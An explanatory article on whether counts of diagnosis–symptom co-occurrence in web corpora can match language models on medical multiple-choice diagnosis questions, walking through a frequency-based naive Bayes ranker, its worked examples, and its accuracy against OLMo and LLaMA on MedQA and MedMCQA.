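# Does the Co-occurrence of Diagnoses and Symptoms in Web Text Predict Language-Model Accuracy on Medical Multiple-Choice Questions?

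## What do medical multiple-choice benchmarks test, and what is a shortcut?

Medical multiple-choice benchmarks are sets of exam questions that researchers use to measure the medical ability of language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Most of the benchmark questions come from real or practice versions of the exams that doctors take for a licence or a training post. The strongest models now score above human experts on some of these benchmarks, but researchers disagree about what these scores measure.

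*Counting Clues* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a typical question. A 35-year-old woman has had double vision for a month, has difficulty climbing stairs, and feels weak when she brushes her hair. The symptoms get worse after exercise and disappear after a few hours' rest. Her right upper eyelid droops, and it droops further when she looks at the ceiling for two minutes. Her arms are weak, and the rest of the examination is normal. The options are myasthenia gravis, polymyositis, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), Guillain-Barré syndrome and multiple sclerosis. The right answer is myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts the signal from nerve to muscle, so muscles tire quickly with use.

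A model that picks myasthenia gravis may have weighed the findings. It may also have seen this exact question and its answer in its training text, or it may have picked the disease whose name appears most often near "double vision" and "drooping eyelid" on web pages. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which a model gets the same score whether it reasons through the case, recognises the answer from the choices, or remembers the question.

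### MedQA and MedMCQA

The benchmark in the example is MedQA. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) assembled 12,723 English questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination, along with larger sets in Chinese. They scraped the English questions, which include both real and mock exam items, from exam-preparation websites (Medbullets, Amboss and Lecturio) where every question was free to read. Anyone who later crawled the web for training text could therefore have collected the same pages.

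The questions are long, averaging about 117 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In a sample of 100, 98 described a patient and then asked for a diagnosis, a treatment, a test or a mechanism. The US exam has three parts, with Step 1 stressing basic science and Steps 2 and 3 stressing clinical reasoning and patient management. Jia and colleagues studied only the 719 MedQA questions that ask for the most likely diagnosis, 256 from Step 1 and 463 from Steps 2 and 3. The step label describes the exam a question came from, so it is only a rough guide to how much reasoning that question needs.

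That choice of subset matters because diagnosis questions favour methods based on word association, so a result on them need not carry over to the rest of MedQA. Jin and colleagues examined where a search engine run over 18 medical textbooks succeeded and failed. It did best on diagnosis questions with a few telltale terms. For example, it readily found passages on migraine for a question about a young woman with recurrent headaches that switch sides and get worse with loud sound or bright light. It did badly when every symptom was common, or when the question needed a second step after the diagnosis, such as naming the gene behind the patient's disease. They also tried an early form of counting, which chose the option whose words were most strongly associated with the question's words within ten-word stretches of the textbooks. Across all question types, this method scored 31.1%, compared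 with 25% for guessing and 36.7% for the best neural model they tried.

Some studies use MedQA with four options and others with five. Jin and colleagues produced a four-option set by deleting one wrong option per question at random, to comply with fair-use law. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori et al., 2023) describes both versions, which use the same 1,273 US test questions. Jia and colleagues use five options, and Nananukul and Kejriwal use four. Blind guessing yields 20% with five options and 25% with four. Subtracting five points from a four-option score does not make the two versions comparable, because the deleted option may have been the tempting one.

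MedMCQA (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is larger than MedQA, with about 193,000 four-option questions from the entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India and from mock tests for them. The questions cover 21 subjects and average about 13 tokens, roughly a ninth as long as MedQA's. Many ask for a single fact, though some describe a patient. Jia and colleagues drew 639 diagnosis questions from MedMCQA as a second test. To limit leakage, Pal and colleagues put the mock tests in the training set and the real exams in the development and test sets, and they removed from those last two sets any question that closely resembled another in the dataset. This protects against leakage from MedMCQA's own training set, but not against leakage from the open web, where much of the material came from, if a model's developers collected it for training.

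### How associations get into a model, and why counting needs an open corpus

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model can learn to associate diseases with symptoms this way without being given a list of which diseases cause which symptoms. If pages about myasthenia gravis often mention drooping eyelids, linking the two phrases improves the model's predictions on those pages, so training strengthens the link.

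What a model can learn this way depends on what people write online, which differs a good deal from what doctors see or write at work. For example, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) report in *Diagnosing our datasets* that the hospital shorthand "AVSS" ("afebrile, vital signs stable") occurs 10,766 times in one collection of discharge notes. They estimate that only 12 of the billions of documents in the Dolma corpus use it in that sense.

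Researchers need a model's training text to count how often a diagnosis appears near a finding, but for most models the developer keeps that text private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on disclosure, found them most opaque about training data and training computation. Their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Counting studies therefore rely on a few open pretraining corpora and the models trained on them.

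Dolma is a corpus of about three trillion tokens of English text that Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) released so that researchers could study how training data shapes a model. About 81% of the tokens come from web pages, and the rest come from code, social media, scientific papers, books and encyclopedias. The Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo models on Dolma, so researchers who search Dolma are searching text close to what those models were pretrained on.

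RedPajama is a looser match to the training data it stands in for. In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to rebuild the training data of LLaMA, Meta's model family, from the short descriptions in Meta's technical report. The result has 1.2 trillion tokens and some known gaps. The report does not list the web snapshots Meta used, so Weber and colleagues chose five themselves, and they later removed a large collection of books over copyright. A model they trained on RedPajama scored 4.1 points lower than the LLaMA model of the same size on a standard set of tests. They attribute the gap partly to the numerical precision of their training run and partly to differences in the data. Counts from RedPajama are therefore estimates of the counts in LLaMA's training data.

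Jia and colleagues use both corpora in *Counting Clues*, where their Frequency-Based Probabilistic Ranker (FBPR) picks a diagnosis from counts alone. They pair Dolma with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and RedPajama with the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Both models are small or old by current standards. Larger open corpora now exist, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. Outsiders still can't do these counts for the leading commercial models because they don't have access to the training text.

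### Four ways to reach "myasthenia gravis"

People use the word "memorisation" for several of the things a model might be doing with the example question, and they need separating.

A model can answer correctly by recalling the specific question, because it saw the vignette and its answer in training. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes verbatim memorisation as the recall of exact sequences of text. Such recall requires contamination, meaning that benchmark questions or answers were in the training text, but a model may retain nothing of a question it was trained on. Researchers test for recall by hiding part of the item. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) had the model complete a partly hidden question and measured how closely its version matched the original. A close match is strong evidence of recall, but a poor match does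 not rule it out.

Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one in four, yet their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, which suggests that recall of specific questions accounts for only part of their scores. Even the one in four may overstate recall because, as Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge, a model can infer a question from distinctive options. An informed reader who sees myasthenia gravis and multiple sclerosis among the options, for example, can infer that the patient is weak and that the problem lies in nerve or muscle. Nananukul and Kejriwal also acknowledge that a failed reconstruction does not prove the question was new to the model.

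A model may instead rely on a general medical association. The question was not in its training data, but thousands of pages containing both "myasthenia gravis" and "drooping eyelid" were, so it rates that diagnosis as likely. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, makes the same distinction. It flags a question as contaminated if the question itself is online, but not if web pages contain only the knowledge behind the answer. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports a related contrast in the output of the models it tested, which had retained meaningful medical knowledge but also reproduced boilerplate, such as the standard notice on a medical website's drug pages. Learning medical associations is not a defect, since medical students spend years doing the same.

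A shortcut is a cue that yields the right answer on a benchmark but fails on cases where the cue is present and the correct answer is different. A model that picks myasthenia gravis whenever an eyelid droops would get the example right. It would still pick myasthenia gravis, now wrongly, if the vignette said that the woman's strength briefly improves with use and the options included Lambert-Eaton myasthenic syndrome, a rarer disorder with that pattern. Drooping eyelids are still associated with myasthenia gravis, but the model errs by relying on that association alone.

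The options can also contain cues that let a model answer without seeing the question, but using them is not always a problematic shortcut. Balepur and colleagues give the example of styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It might instead infer that the question is about recycling, because the other items do not degrade, and choose the soda can on that basis. Balepur and colleagues consider the first a problematic shortcut and the second fairly benign, since the model has in effect worked out the question and answered it.

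Reasoning from the patient's findings means using them together, including those that count against an option. Polymyositis weakens the shoulders and hips, which fits the patient's difficulty with stairs and a hairbrush, but it does not usually affect the eyelids. ALS usually spares the muscles that move the eyes. Weakness from either disease does not go away after a few hours' rest. Weakness that comes with exertion, improves with rest and involves the eyes points to myasthenia gravis. Every step in this reasoning uses a learned association, but the findings also constrain one another, and the conclusion changes when a decisive finding changes.

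All four lead to option A, so recording only the letter does not show which one the model used. A model could also recall the answers to some questions, take shortcuts on others and reason about the rest. In that case, it is useful to ask how much of its accuracy comes from each.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. One of its examples is a system that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The system had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal marker on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

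As a toy example, they also trained a network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the layout changed, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned positions and ignored shapes. Ordinary test sets don't reveal this kind of failure because researchers usually make them by splitting one collection at random, so any coincidence in the training data also appears in the test data. To expose a shortcut, researchers need test data in which the coincidence no longer holds.

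MedNLI, a medical dataset about inference between sentences, contains a well-studied shortcut. Each item pairs a premise from an intensive-care patient's notes with a hypothesis that a physician wrote for it. The model must decide whether the hypothesis is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false given the premise. Without the premise, it should do no better than guessing, which gives 33.3% because the three labels are equally common. But *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (Herlihy and Rudinger, 2021) reports that a simple word-based classifier trained on the hypotheses alone labelled 62.6% of the test items correctly. *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (Romanov and Shivade, 2018), which introduced the dataset, had already reported a similar figure of 61.9.

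Herlihy and Rudinger traced the clues to the physicians' writing habits. When asked for a false statement about a very sick patient, physicians tended to write that something was normal or absent, and 83.8% of the pairs that fitted this pattern were labelled "definitely false". For statements that might be true, they tended to mention common conditions and behaviours such as obesity or smoking. Herlihy and Rudinger then used a filtering algorithm to remove the items that simple classifiers could easily label. On the harder items that remained, the premise-blind classifier's accuracy dropped to 40%, close to the 37% expected from always choosing the most common label. Some of that drop is expected, because the filter removes the items on which such a classifier succeeds. The experiment shows that the shortcut is available, but not whether a stronger model that is also given the premise would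 use it.

The cue in MedNLI is an artifact of how people wrote the dataset. The word "normal" is not in itself evidence about whether a statement is true of a given patient, whereas a drooping eyelid is evidence for myasthenia gravis, both in the exam and in the clinic. A rule that picks diagnoses by association will therefore often be right for a sound medical reason, which makes it harder to detect than the MedNLI classifier and harder to call a shortcut.

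## How can word counts choose a diagnosis?

Rules that pick answers by association are easy to build, and researchers built several long before language models could pass medical exams. Such a rule counts how often two phrases appear near each other in a large body of text (their co-occurrence count), adjusts for how common the phrases are overall, and picks the option most strongly associated with the question. Jia and colleagues' ranker, FBPR, applies this approach to diagnoses and is simple enough to work through by hand.

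### Synonym tests and school science

In *Mining the Web for Synonyms* (2001), Turney used a search engine to answer synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). One question asks which of "imposed", "believed", "requested" and "correlated" is closest in meaning to "levied". For each option, Turney's method, PMI-IR, calculates the fraction of web pages containing that option on which "levied" appears within ten words of it. For "imposed", this is 2,299 out of 1,147,535 pages, or about 20 in 10,000. The other three options are each below one in 10,000, so the method selects "imposed".

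"Requested" appears near "levied" on 216 pages and "believed" on only 80. But "requested" appears on almost 7.5 million pages overall and "believed" on about 2.2 million, so dividing by these totals puts "believed" slightly ahead.

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of association. It is the logarithm of p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)), where p(x, y) is the probability that two words occur together and p(x) × p(y) is what that probability would be if the words were independent. In a synonym question, p("levied") is the same for every option, and taking a logarithm does not change which option scores highest, so the formula simplifies to the division above. IR stands for information retrieval, meaning the search engine.

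PMI-IR got 59 of 80 questions right, or 73.75%. Applicants to US colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5% on the same questions. Counting words anywhere in the same document, rather than only near each other, gave just 62.5%. Turney gained one question by leaving out pages with "not" close to either word. He did this because opposites such as "big" and "small" appear in much the same places as synonyms. Two years later Terra and Clarke, in *Frequency Estimates for Statistical Word Similarity Measures*, raised the score on these questions to 81.25%. They used PMI on their own collection of 53 billion words of web text, and windows of 16 to 32 words worked best.

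Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, used PMI to find questions that cannot be answered by word association. They ran two simple programs on 7,787 science questions from school exams, mostly for children aged 8 to 13. One program searched the web for a sentence that stated the answer. The other, a co-occurrence solver, broke the question and each option into words and short phrases, computed the PMI of every pairing within ten-word windows, and chose the option with the highest average. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), and the rest became the Easy Set.

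One of the easy questions asks which property of air a barometer measures. "Barometer" and "pressure" appear together unusually often, so the solver gets it right. A harder one asks which property of a mineral you can determine just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but "mineral" is strongly linked to the incorrect options "hardness" and "mass", so the solver gets it wrong.

The co-occurrence solver scored 77.8% on the Easy test questions and 2.0% on the Challenge ones. The Challenge score is low because that set was built from questions the solver failed. Across both sets it scored about 53%, against 25% for guessing, so word association alone can answer many questions on exams written for children. The filter that separates the sets is rough, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge. Some questions are in the Easy Set only because one of the programs guessed well, and a Challenge question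 may need only a fact that neither program found. Jin and colleagues tried the same kind of word-counting solver on MedQA.

### Programs that rank diagnoses

Medicine has its own tradition of choosing diagnoses by numerical weights. DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital developed in the 1980s and still maintains, is one of the best-known examples. A doctor enters a patient's findings, and DXplain returns a ranked list of diseases that would explain them. Its knowledge base holds more than 2,680 disease profiles, more than 6,100 findings and hundreds of thousands of data points relating the two. Its developers call the ranking "quasiprobabilistic". When the findings are vague and support many diseases about equally, DXplain puts common diseases ahead of rare ones.

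*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 as they stood in March 2024. The 36 test cases were difficult, based on real patients and, to the researchers' knowledge, unpublished. The language models received the text of each case. DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary, so three physicians marked the findings in each case, and two of the researchers translated those marked by at least two physicians into DXplain's terms. Each system then produced a ranked list of 25 diagnoses.

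With laboratory results included, the correct diagnosis was on DXplain's list in 26 of the 36 cases, on GPT-4's in 23 and on Gemini's in 21. Without them, the figures were 20, 15 and 14. None of these differences was statistically significant. Jia and colleagues cite the study as evidence that expert systems still surpass language models on unpublished cases, but 36 cases are too few to establish this, and both language models are now well out of date. The systems missed different cases. DXplain listed the diagnosis in 7 of the 12 cases that GPT-4 missed, and at least one of the language models listed it in 6 of the 9 that DXplain missed.

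DXplain's errors are easy to trace. In a case of aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery), the patient had three weeks of chest pain, and DXplain's knowledge base gave too much negative weight to such a long history. Its developers can find that weight and change it. FBPR also ranks diagnoses from a list of findings, and anyone can inspect its numbers too, but they are counts of what people happened to write rather than weights set by experts.

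### From a patient to five phrases

GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, supplies the few short phrases that FBPR searches for. It receives the patient's story without the final question or the answer options. The prompt is to list the five most informative clinical concepts, which can be symptoms, signs, known diagnoses or treatments. Each phrase can have at most four words and should keep the story's wording where that is short enough. The phrases cannot include numbers or generic exam terms such as "test" or "imaging".

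Jia and colleagues preferred this to standard software for finding medical terms because the next step searches for exact phrases. For the woman with double vision from the earlier example, Google's Healthcare API returned "weakness" and "hair" as separate terms. Counting the web pages that mention both a disease and hair helps very little in diagnosing a patient who gets tired brushing her hair.

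GPT-4o extracted "double vision", "difficulty climbing stairs", "muscle weakness", "drooping eyelid" and "diminished motor strength" from the same vignette. The list omits the two findings a doctor would rely on most to distinguish myasthenia gravis from the other options: weakness that gets worse with exercise and goes away with rest, and an eyelid that droops further during a long upward look. A longer list for this patient does include "symptoms worse after exercise" and "symptoms improve with rest", but the five-phrase version has no room for them, so FBPR chooses a diagnosis without them.

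GPT-4o then labels each phrase as affirmed or negated, using a second prompt. It should label a phrase as negated only if the vignette explicitly denies it, which happened in just 16 of the 719 MedQA questions. FBPR leaves negated phrases out of the score. Jia and colleagues also tried ignoring the labels, and tried giving a diagnosis credit for every mention that did not have the denied finding nearby. The results hardly changed because there were so few negated phrases. The second alternative is also doubtful in principle, since a page may describe the finding in other words. The calculation leaves out the statement that the rest of the woman's examination was normal, which a doctor would use to rule out diagnoses.

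### Counting in the corpus

FBPR gets its counts from Infini-gram, an index that finds how often any phrase occurs in a corpus of trillions of tokens without rereading the corpus for each query. C(d) is the number of times diagnosis d occurs in the corpus, and C(d, x) is the number of times d occurs within 1,000 tokens of phrase x.

That window is much wider than the ten-word window used by PMI-IR and the ARC solver. More than eight average-length MedQA questions would fit inside it. Two phrases can count as co-occurring when they are in different paragraphs, or even in entries for different diseases on one long page.

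Infini-gram matches tokens exactly, and "Myasthenia gravis" at the start of a sentence has different tokens from "myasthenia gravis" in the middle of one. FBPR therefore searches for every phrase with and without a capital letter and with and without a leading space, and combines the counts, but it does not search for synonyms. When a phrase occurs more than 500,000 times, Infini-gram estimates its co-occurrences instead of counting them all.

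### From Bayes' rule to a score

The score starts from Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of the evidence given a diagnosis into the probability of the diagnosis given the evidence. Write x₁ to xₖ′ for the affirmed phrases, where k′ is how many there are (usually five). Then

P(d | x₁, …, xₖ′) = P(x₁, …, xₖ′ | d) × P(d) / P(x₁, …, xₖ′)

P(d) is the prior, the probability of the diagnosis before considering the findings. P(x₁, …, xₖ′ | d) is the probability of seeing these findings together if the diagnosis is d. The denominator, the overall probability of the findings, is the same for all five options, so it cannot affect their order and FBPR omits it.

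The probability of all the findings together is nearly impossible to count directly, because very few pages contain one particular set of five phrases. Naive Bayes gets around this by assuming that, once you know the diagnosis, the findings are independent of one another. Knowing that a patient with myasthenia gravis has double vision would then tell you nothing more about whether her eyelid droops. Under that assumption, the joint probability is just a product:

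P(x₁, …, xₖ′ | d) = P(x₁ | d) × … × P(xₖ′ | d)

FBPR uses counts to estimate P(x | d) as C(d, x) / C(d), the share of the diagnosis's mentions that have the phrase nearby. It estimates the prior as C(d) / N, where N is the number of tokens in the corpus. For myasthenia gravis in RedPajama, the prior is 172,022 out of about 1.4 trillion, or roughly one in eight million. The prior reflects how much people write about the disease, which may differ a lot from how many patients have it.

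In the resulting product, C(d) is in the denominator once for every phrase, so k′ times, and in the numerator once, from the prior. One pair cancels and k′ − 1 copies remain in the denominator. N is the same for every option, so it drops out as well. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and adding a small constant of 0.001 to each count avoids the logarithm of zero. The score is

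S(d) = Σ log(C(d, xᵢ) + 0.001) − (k′ − 1) × log(C(d) + 0.001)

where Σ means adding up over the affirmed phrases and the logarithms are natural ones. FBPR picks the diagnosis with the highest score.

The second term is there because widely discussed diseases co-occur with almost everything. Suppose people write ten times as much about disease A as about disease B, and A's co-occurrence count with each of the five phrases is also ten times B's. The findings then don't favor either disease. The first term gives A an advantage of five times log 10, or 11.5, and the second subtracts four times log 10, or 9.2. The remaining 2.3 corresponds to a single factor of ten, which is the prior. FBPR deliberately keeps this part of the effect of a disease's popularity, on the grounds that a disease mentioned more often is more likely to begin with.

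PMI-IR has no such prior. For one word pair, its ratio equals C(d, x) / C(d), which gives no bonus to common options. This makes sense for synonyms, because a common word is no more likely to be the right answer. With a single phrase, FBPR's second term is zero because k′ − 1 is zero, so the method picks the diagnosis with the most raw co-occurrences.

### The myasthenia gravis question

Jia and colleagues give the RedPajama counts for the woman with double vision. The total for multiple sclerosis is rounded here.

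| Diagnosis | Total mentions | Muscle weakness | Double vision | Drooping eyelid | Difficulty climbing stairs | Diminished motor strength | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myasthenia gravis | 172,022 | 49,850 | 5,363 | 347 | 66 | 0 | −25.69 |
| Polymyositis | 58,044 | 13,024 | 225 | 3 | 103 | 0 | −30.16 |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | 88,262 | 11,205 | 815 | 14 | 26 | 0 | −30.54 |
| Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis | 337,568 | 16,886 | 654 | 16 | 49 | 0 | −34.94 |
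| Multiple sclerosis | about 1,500,000 | 27,264 | 10,611 | 63 | 45 | 0 | −36.36 |

For myasthenia gravis, the logarithms of the five co-occurrence counts (each with 0.001 added) are 10.82, 8.59, 5.85, 4.19 and −6.91, which sum to 22.535. The logarithm of 172,022 is 12.055, and four times that is 48.22. Subtracting this from the sum gives a score of −25.69. For polymyositis, the same steps give 13.72 minus 43.88, or −30.16. The scores are negative because they are logarithms of very small numbers, and only the differences between them are meaningful. The gap of 4.47 between first and second place makes myasthenia gravis about 88 times as probable as polymyositis under FBPR.

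The factor of 88 combines a separate factor for each of four symptoms. "Muscle weakness" appears near 29% of the mentions of myasthenia gravis and 22% of the mentions of polymyositis, so it favours myasthenia gravis by a factor of only 1.3. "Difficulty climbing stairs" favours polymyositis by 4.6, which is medically reasonable for a disease of the shoulder and hip muscles. "Double vision" favours myasthenia gravis by 8 and "drooping eyelid" by 39. The eye findings decide the question, as they would for a doctor. But the factor of 39 is based on only three appearances of "drooping eyelid" near "polymyositis" in more than a trillion tokens.

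Multiple sclerosis co-occurs with "double vision" 10,611 times and myasthenia gravis 5,363 times, so FBPR would choose multiple sclerosis if that were the only phrase. This would be a plausible answer, since double vision is a common symptom of multiple sclerosis. But those co-occurrences are only 0.7% of the mentions of multiple sclerosis, compared with 3.1% for myasthenia gravis. Adding "drooping eyelid" as a second phrase puts myasthenia gravis ahead by a factor of about 24. With all five phrases, multiple sclerosis falls to last place.

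### What a zero costs

Without the constant of 0.001, a single missing co-occurrence would multiply a diagnosis's probability by zero and eliminate it, however well everything else fitted. Statisticians call this fix smoothing, but a constant as small as 0.001 smooths very little. Going from zero co-occurrences to one raises the score by log(1.001 / 0.001), or about 6.9, as much as going from one to a thousand. With a constant of 1, the same step from zero to one would add only 0.7.

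A step of 6.9 is larger than the gap between myasthenia gravis and polymyositis. If RedPajama contained no co-occurrences of "myasthenia gravis" and "difficulty climbing stairs" instead of 66, the score for myasthenia gravis would fall by 11.1 to −36.78, and the correct answer would drop from first place to last. So on questions with rare diseases or unusual wording, the ranking can depend more on which associations the corpus contains than on how strong they are.

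A phrase that appears near none of the options can still change their order. "Diminished motor strength" has a count of zero for all five diagnoses and subtracts 6.91 from each of them. It also raises k′ from four to five, which subtracts the logarithm of each diagnosis's own total one more time and so lowers the common diagnoses the most. This extra subtraction exactly cancels the prior. Without the phrase, myasthenia gravis still wins comfortably, but Guillain-Barré syndrome moves ahead of polymyositis (−12.24 against −12.28), and multiple sclerosis moves from last place to just ahead of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis.

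This is partly reasonable, because a phrase's absence from 1.5 million mentions of a disease is better evidence of no link than its absence from 58,000. But people with any of these diseases do lose strength, and the phrase is missing only because few people write "diminished motor strength". The more phrases FBPR uses, the more often this can happen, which may partly explain why accuracy fell slightly when Jia and colleagues didn't limit how many GPT-4o could extract.

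### A question that FBPR gets wrong

Jia and colleagues also give an example of a failure. A 5-year-old girl has grown underarm and pubic hair over two months, and her physical development is at the fourth of five stages of puberty. An ultrasound shows an ovarian mass, and her estrogen is high. The right answer is granulosa cell tumour, an ovarian tumour that can produce estrogen and so cause early puberty.

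GPT-4o's five phrases were "excessive hair growth", "axillary hair", "pubic hair", "ovarian mass" and "elevated estrogen". FBPR ranked congenital adrenal hyperplasia first, at −16.35. In this inherited disorder, the adrenal glands usually make too much male hormone, and early body hair is a typical sign. McCune-Albright syndrome, a genetic disorder that can also cause early puberty, came second at −16.84, and granulosa cell tumour third at −18.11. The other two options, idiopathic precocious puberty and Sertoli-Leydig tumour, scored much lower, at −37.06 and −42.28, probably because of zero counts.

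Three of the five phrases describe the same observation, that the girl has grown body hair. A page about early puberty that mentions pubic hair is very likely to mention axillary hair too, whatever disease it is about, so the second phrase adds little to the first. Naive Bayes treats them as separate clues and multiplies their weights. If each of the three were four times as common, per mention, near congenital adrenal hyperplasia as near granulosa cell tumour, FBPR would count the hair as favouring congenital adrenal hyperplasia by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, when it really favours it by not much more than 4.

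The actual gap between the two diagnoses is 1.76, a factor of just under six. If each hair phrase favours congenital adrenal hyperplasia by a factor of about two and a half, counting the hair once instead of three times would put granulosa cell tumour ahead of it. McCune-Albright syndrome would still rank above granulosa cell tumour, unless the hair phrases favour it too.

Merging the three phrases would fix the double counting, but FBPR would still not take into account how the mass and the high estrogen change what the hair means to a doctor. A hormone-producing tumour can explain a child's early puberty, so once the ultrasound has shown a mass, the hair gives little reason to suspect the adrenal glands. Naive Bayes gives the hair the same weight whether or not there is a mass. Changing that would require counts of how often the findings occur together for each diagnosis, and for most combinations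 those counts would be close to zero even in a corpus of this size.

The question that FBPR gets right has the same overlap, since "muscle weakness", "difficulty climbing stairs" and "diminished motor strength" all describe weak muscles. There, the repetition did not favour a wrong option strongly enough to outweigh the eye findings. Choosing an answer only requires the right diagnosis to come first, so a method can choose well even when its probabilities are badly wrong. The probabilities are much less reliable. If you convert the scores on each question into probabilities that add up to one, FBPR running on Dolma gives its first choice more than 99% on about a quarter of the MedQA questions, and it is right on 59.4% of those.

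## How does counting compare with language models in overall accuracy?

FBPR correctly answers a little under half of the 719 MedQA diagnosis questions. The two language models that Jia and colleagues compared it with do about as well, but both are far weaker than current models.

### The test

Jia and colleagues took their questions from MedQA's training split, which has 10,178. They kept the 719 (about 7%) that end with "which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" (588 questions) or "what is the most likely diagnosis?" (131). At that rate, the official test split of 1,273 questions would have supplied only about 90. The filter misses questions that ask for a diagnosis in other words, such as those asking for the most likely cause of a patient's symptoms.

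Using the training split would be unfair if the language models had already trained on it. Jia and colleagues state that these questions are not in either corpus or in the data used to fine-tune OLMo. FBPR is not trained on the questions, so the choice of split does not affect it.

Both models answered zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained the question and its five options but no worked examples. A program then extracted the chosen letter from each reply. Unlike LLaMA 65B, OLMo Instruct 7B has had extra training in following instructions. The program found no usable answer in 32 of LLaMA's replies, and these counted as wrong.

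| Method | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FBPR on Dolma | 46.7% | 43.1 to 50.3 |
| OLMo Instruct 7B | 44.1% | 40.5 to 47.7 |
| FBPR on RedPajama | 44.5% | 40.9 to 48.1 |
| LLaMA 65B | 47.0% | 43.4 to 50.6 |
| Guessing | 20% | |

Jia and colleagues calculated the intervals with a bootstrap. They drew 719 questions at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculated each accuracy, doing this 10,000 times. The interval shows how much a score varies with which questions happen to be in the set. Even the lowest bound, 40.5%, is twice the score for guessing, so the counts clearly carry information about the right diagnosis.

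FBPR is 2.6 points ahead of OLMo and 2.5 points behind LLaMA. LLaMA has about nine times as many parameters as OLMo but scores only 2.9 points higher on these questions.

### Is it a tie?

Because both methods answered the same questions, they can be compared with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong. Based on the published percentages, FBPR alone was right on about 158 questions and OLMo alone on about 139. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven across the 297 questions would occur by chance about 30% of the time, which is what the reported p-value of 0.30 means. For RedPajama and LLaMA, the split is about 146 to 164 and the p-value is 0.33, so neither difference is statistically significant.

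This does not establish that the methods are equally accurate, because a high p-value can also mean that the test had too few questions to detect a difference. The counts above give a 95% interval for the difference in accuracy that runs from FBPR being about 2 points worse than OLMo to about 7 points better. Against LLaMA, the interval runs from FBPR being about 7 points worse to about 2 points better. A test of this size would miss a true five-point difference nearly half the time.

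To show equivalence, researchers choose in advance a margin too small to matter, say three points either way, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. With 719 questions and this much disagreement between the methods, the interval would have extended nearly five points in each direction even if the scores had tied, so the study could not have shown equivalence within three points. Jia and colleagues' word "comparable" is fair if it means that the scores are close and the data do not show which method is better.

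LLaMA gave unusable replies to 32 questions, about 13 of which FBPR answered correctly. On the remaining 687, LLaMA scores about 49.2% and FBPR about 44.7%, which widens the gap to 4.5 points. This gap is still not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.08), but it suggests that some of the apparent tie comes from LLaMA's trouble with the answer format.

### Exam steps, more phrases and a second benchmark

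With Dolma, FBPR scored 51.2% on Step 1 questions and 44.3% on Step 2 and 3 questions. Jia and colleagues suggest that the later exams demand more multi-step reasoning, for which counting works less well, but the evidence for this is weak. A seven-point gap between groups of 256 and 463 questions would arise by chance about 8% of the time, and with RedPajama the gap shrinks to 2.5 points (46.1% against 43.6%).

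The number of phrases makes more difference, at least for one corpus. When Jia and colleagues removed the limit on how many clinical concepts GPT-4o could list, it typically gave nine instead of five. FBPR's accuracy fell from 46.7% to 45.1% on Dolma, where it remained level with OLMo. On RedPajama it fell from 44.5% to 40.9%, six points below LLaMA. A six-point gap would be statistically significant if the two methods disagreed about as often as before. The near-tie with LLaMA therefore depends partly on the five-phrase limit.

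On the 639 MedMCQA diagnosis questions, FBPR using Dolma scored 52.7% (52.4% with unlimited phrases) and OLMo scored 54.9%. OLMo's lead of 2.2 points is about 14 questions, which could easily be chance. Both scores are higher than on MedQA, but these questions have only four options. A different language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, extracted the phrases for this test, and with its phrases FBPR scored 44.0% on MedQA. The MedMCQA result is useful mainly because it shows that counting and OLMo also score close together on a different country's exams, but it does not compare counting with a stronger model.

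### The 2020 baselines

FBPR's score of 46.7% is ten percentage points higher than the best English result Jin and colleagues obtained when MedQA came out in 2020. That result, 36.7%, came from BioBERT-Large, a language model trained on biomedical papers and then fine-tuned on MedQA's training questions. Their search engine, which had no training, scored 36.1% and matched or beat most of the neural models. Their own co-occurrence method scored 31.1%.

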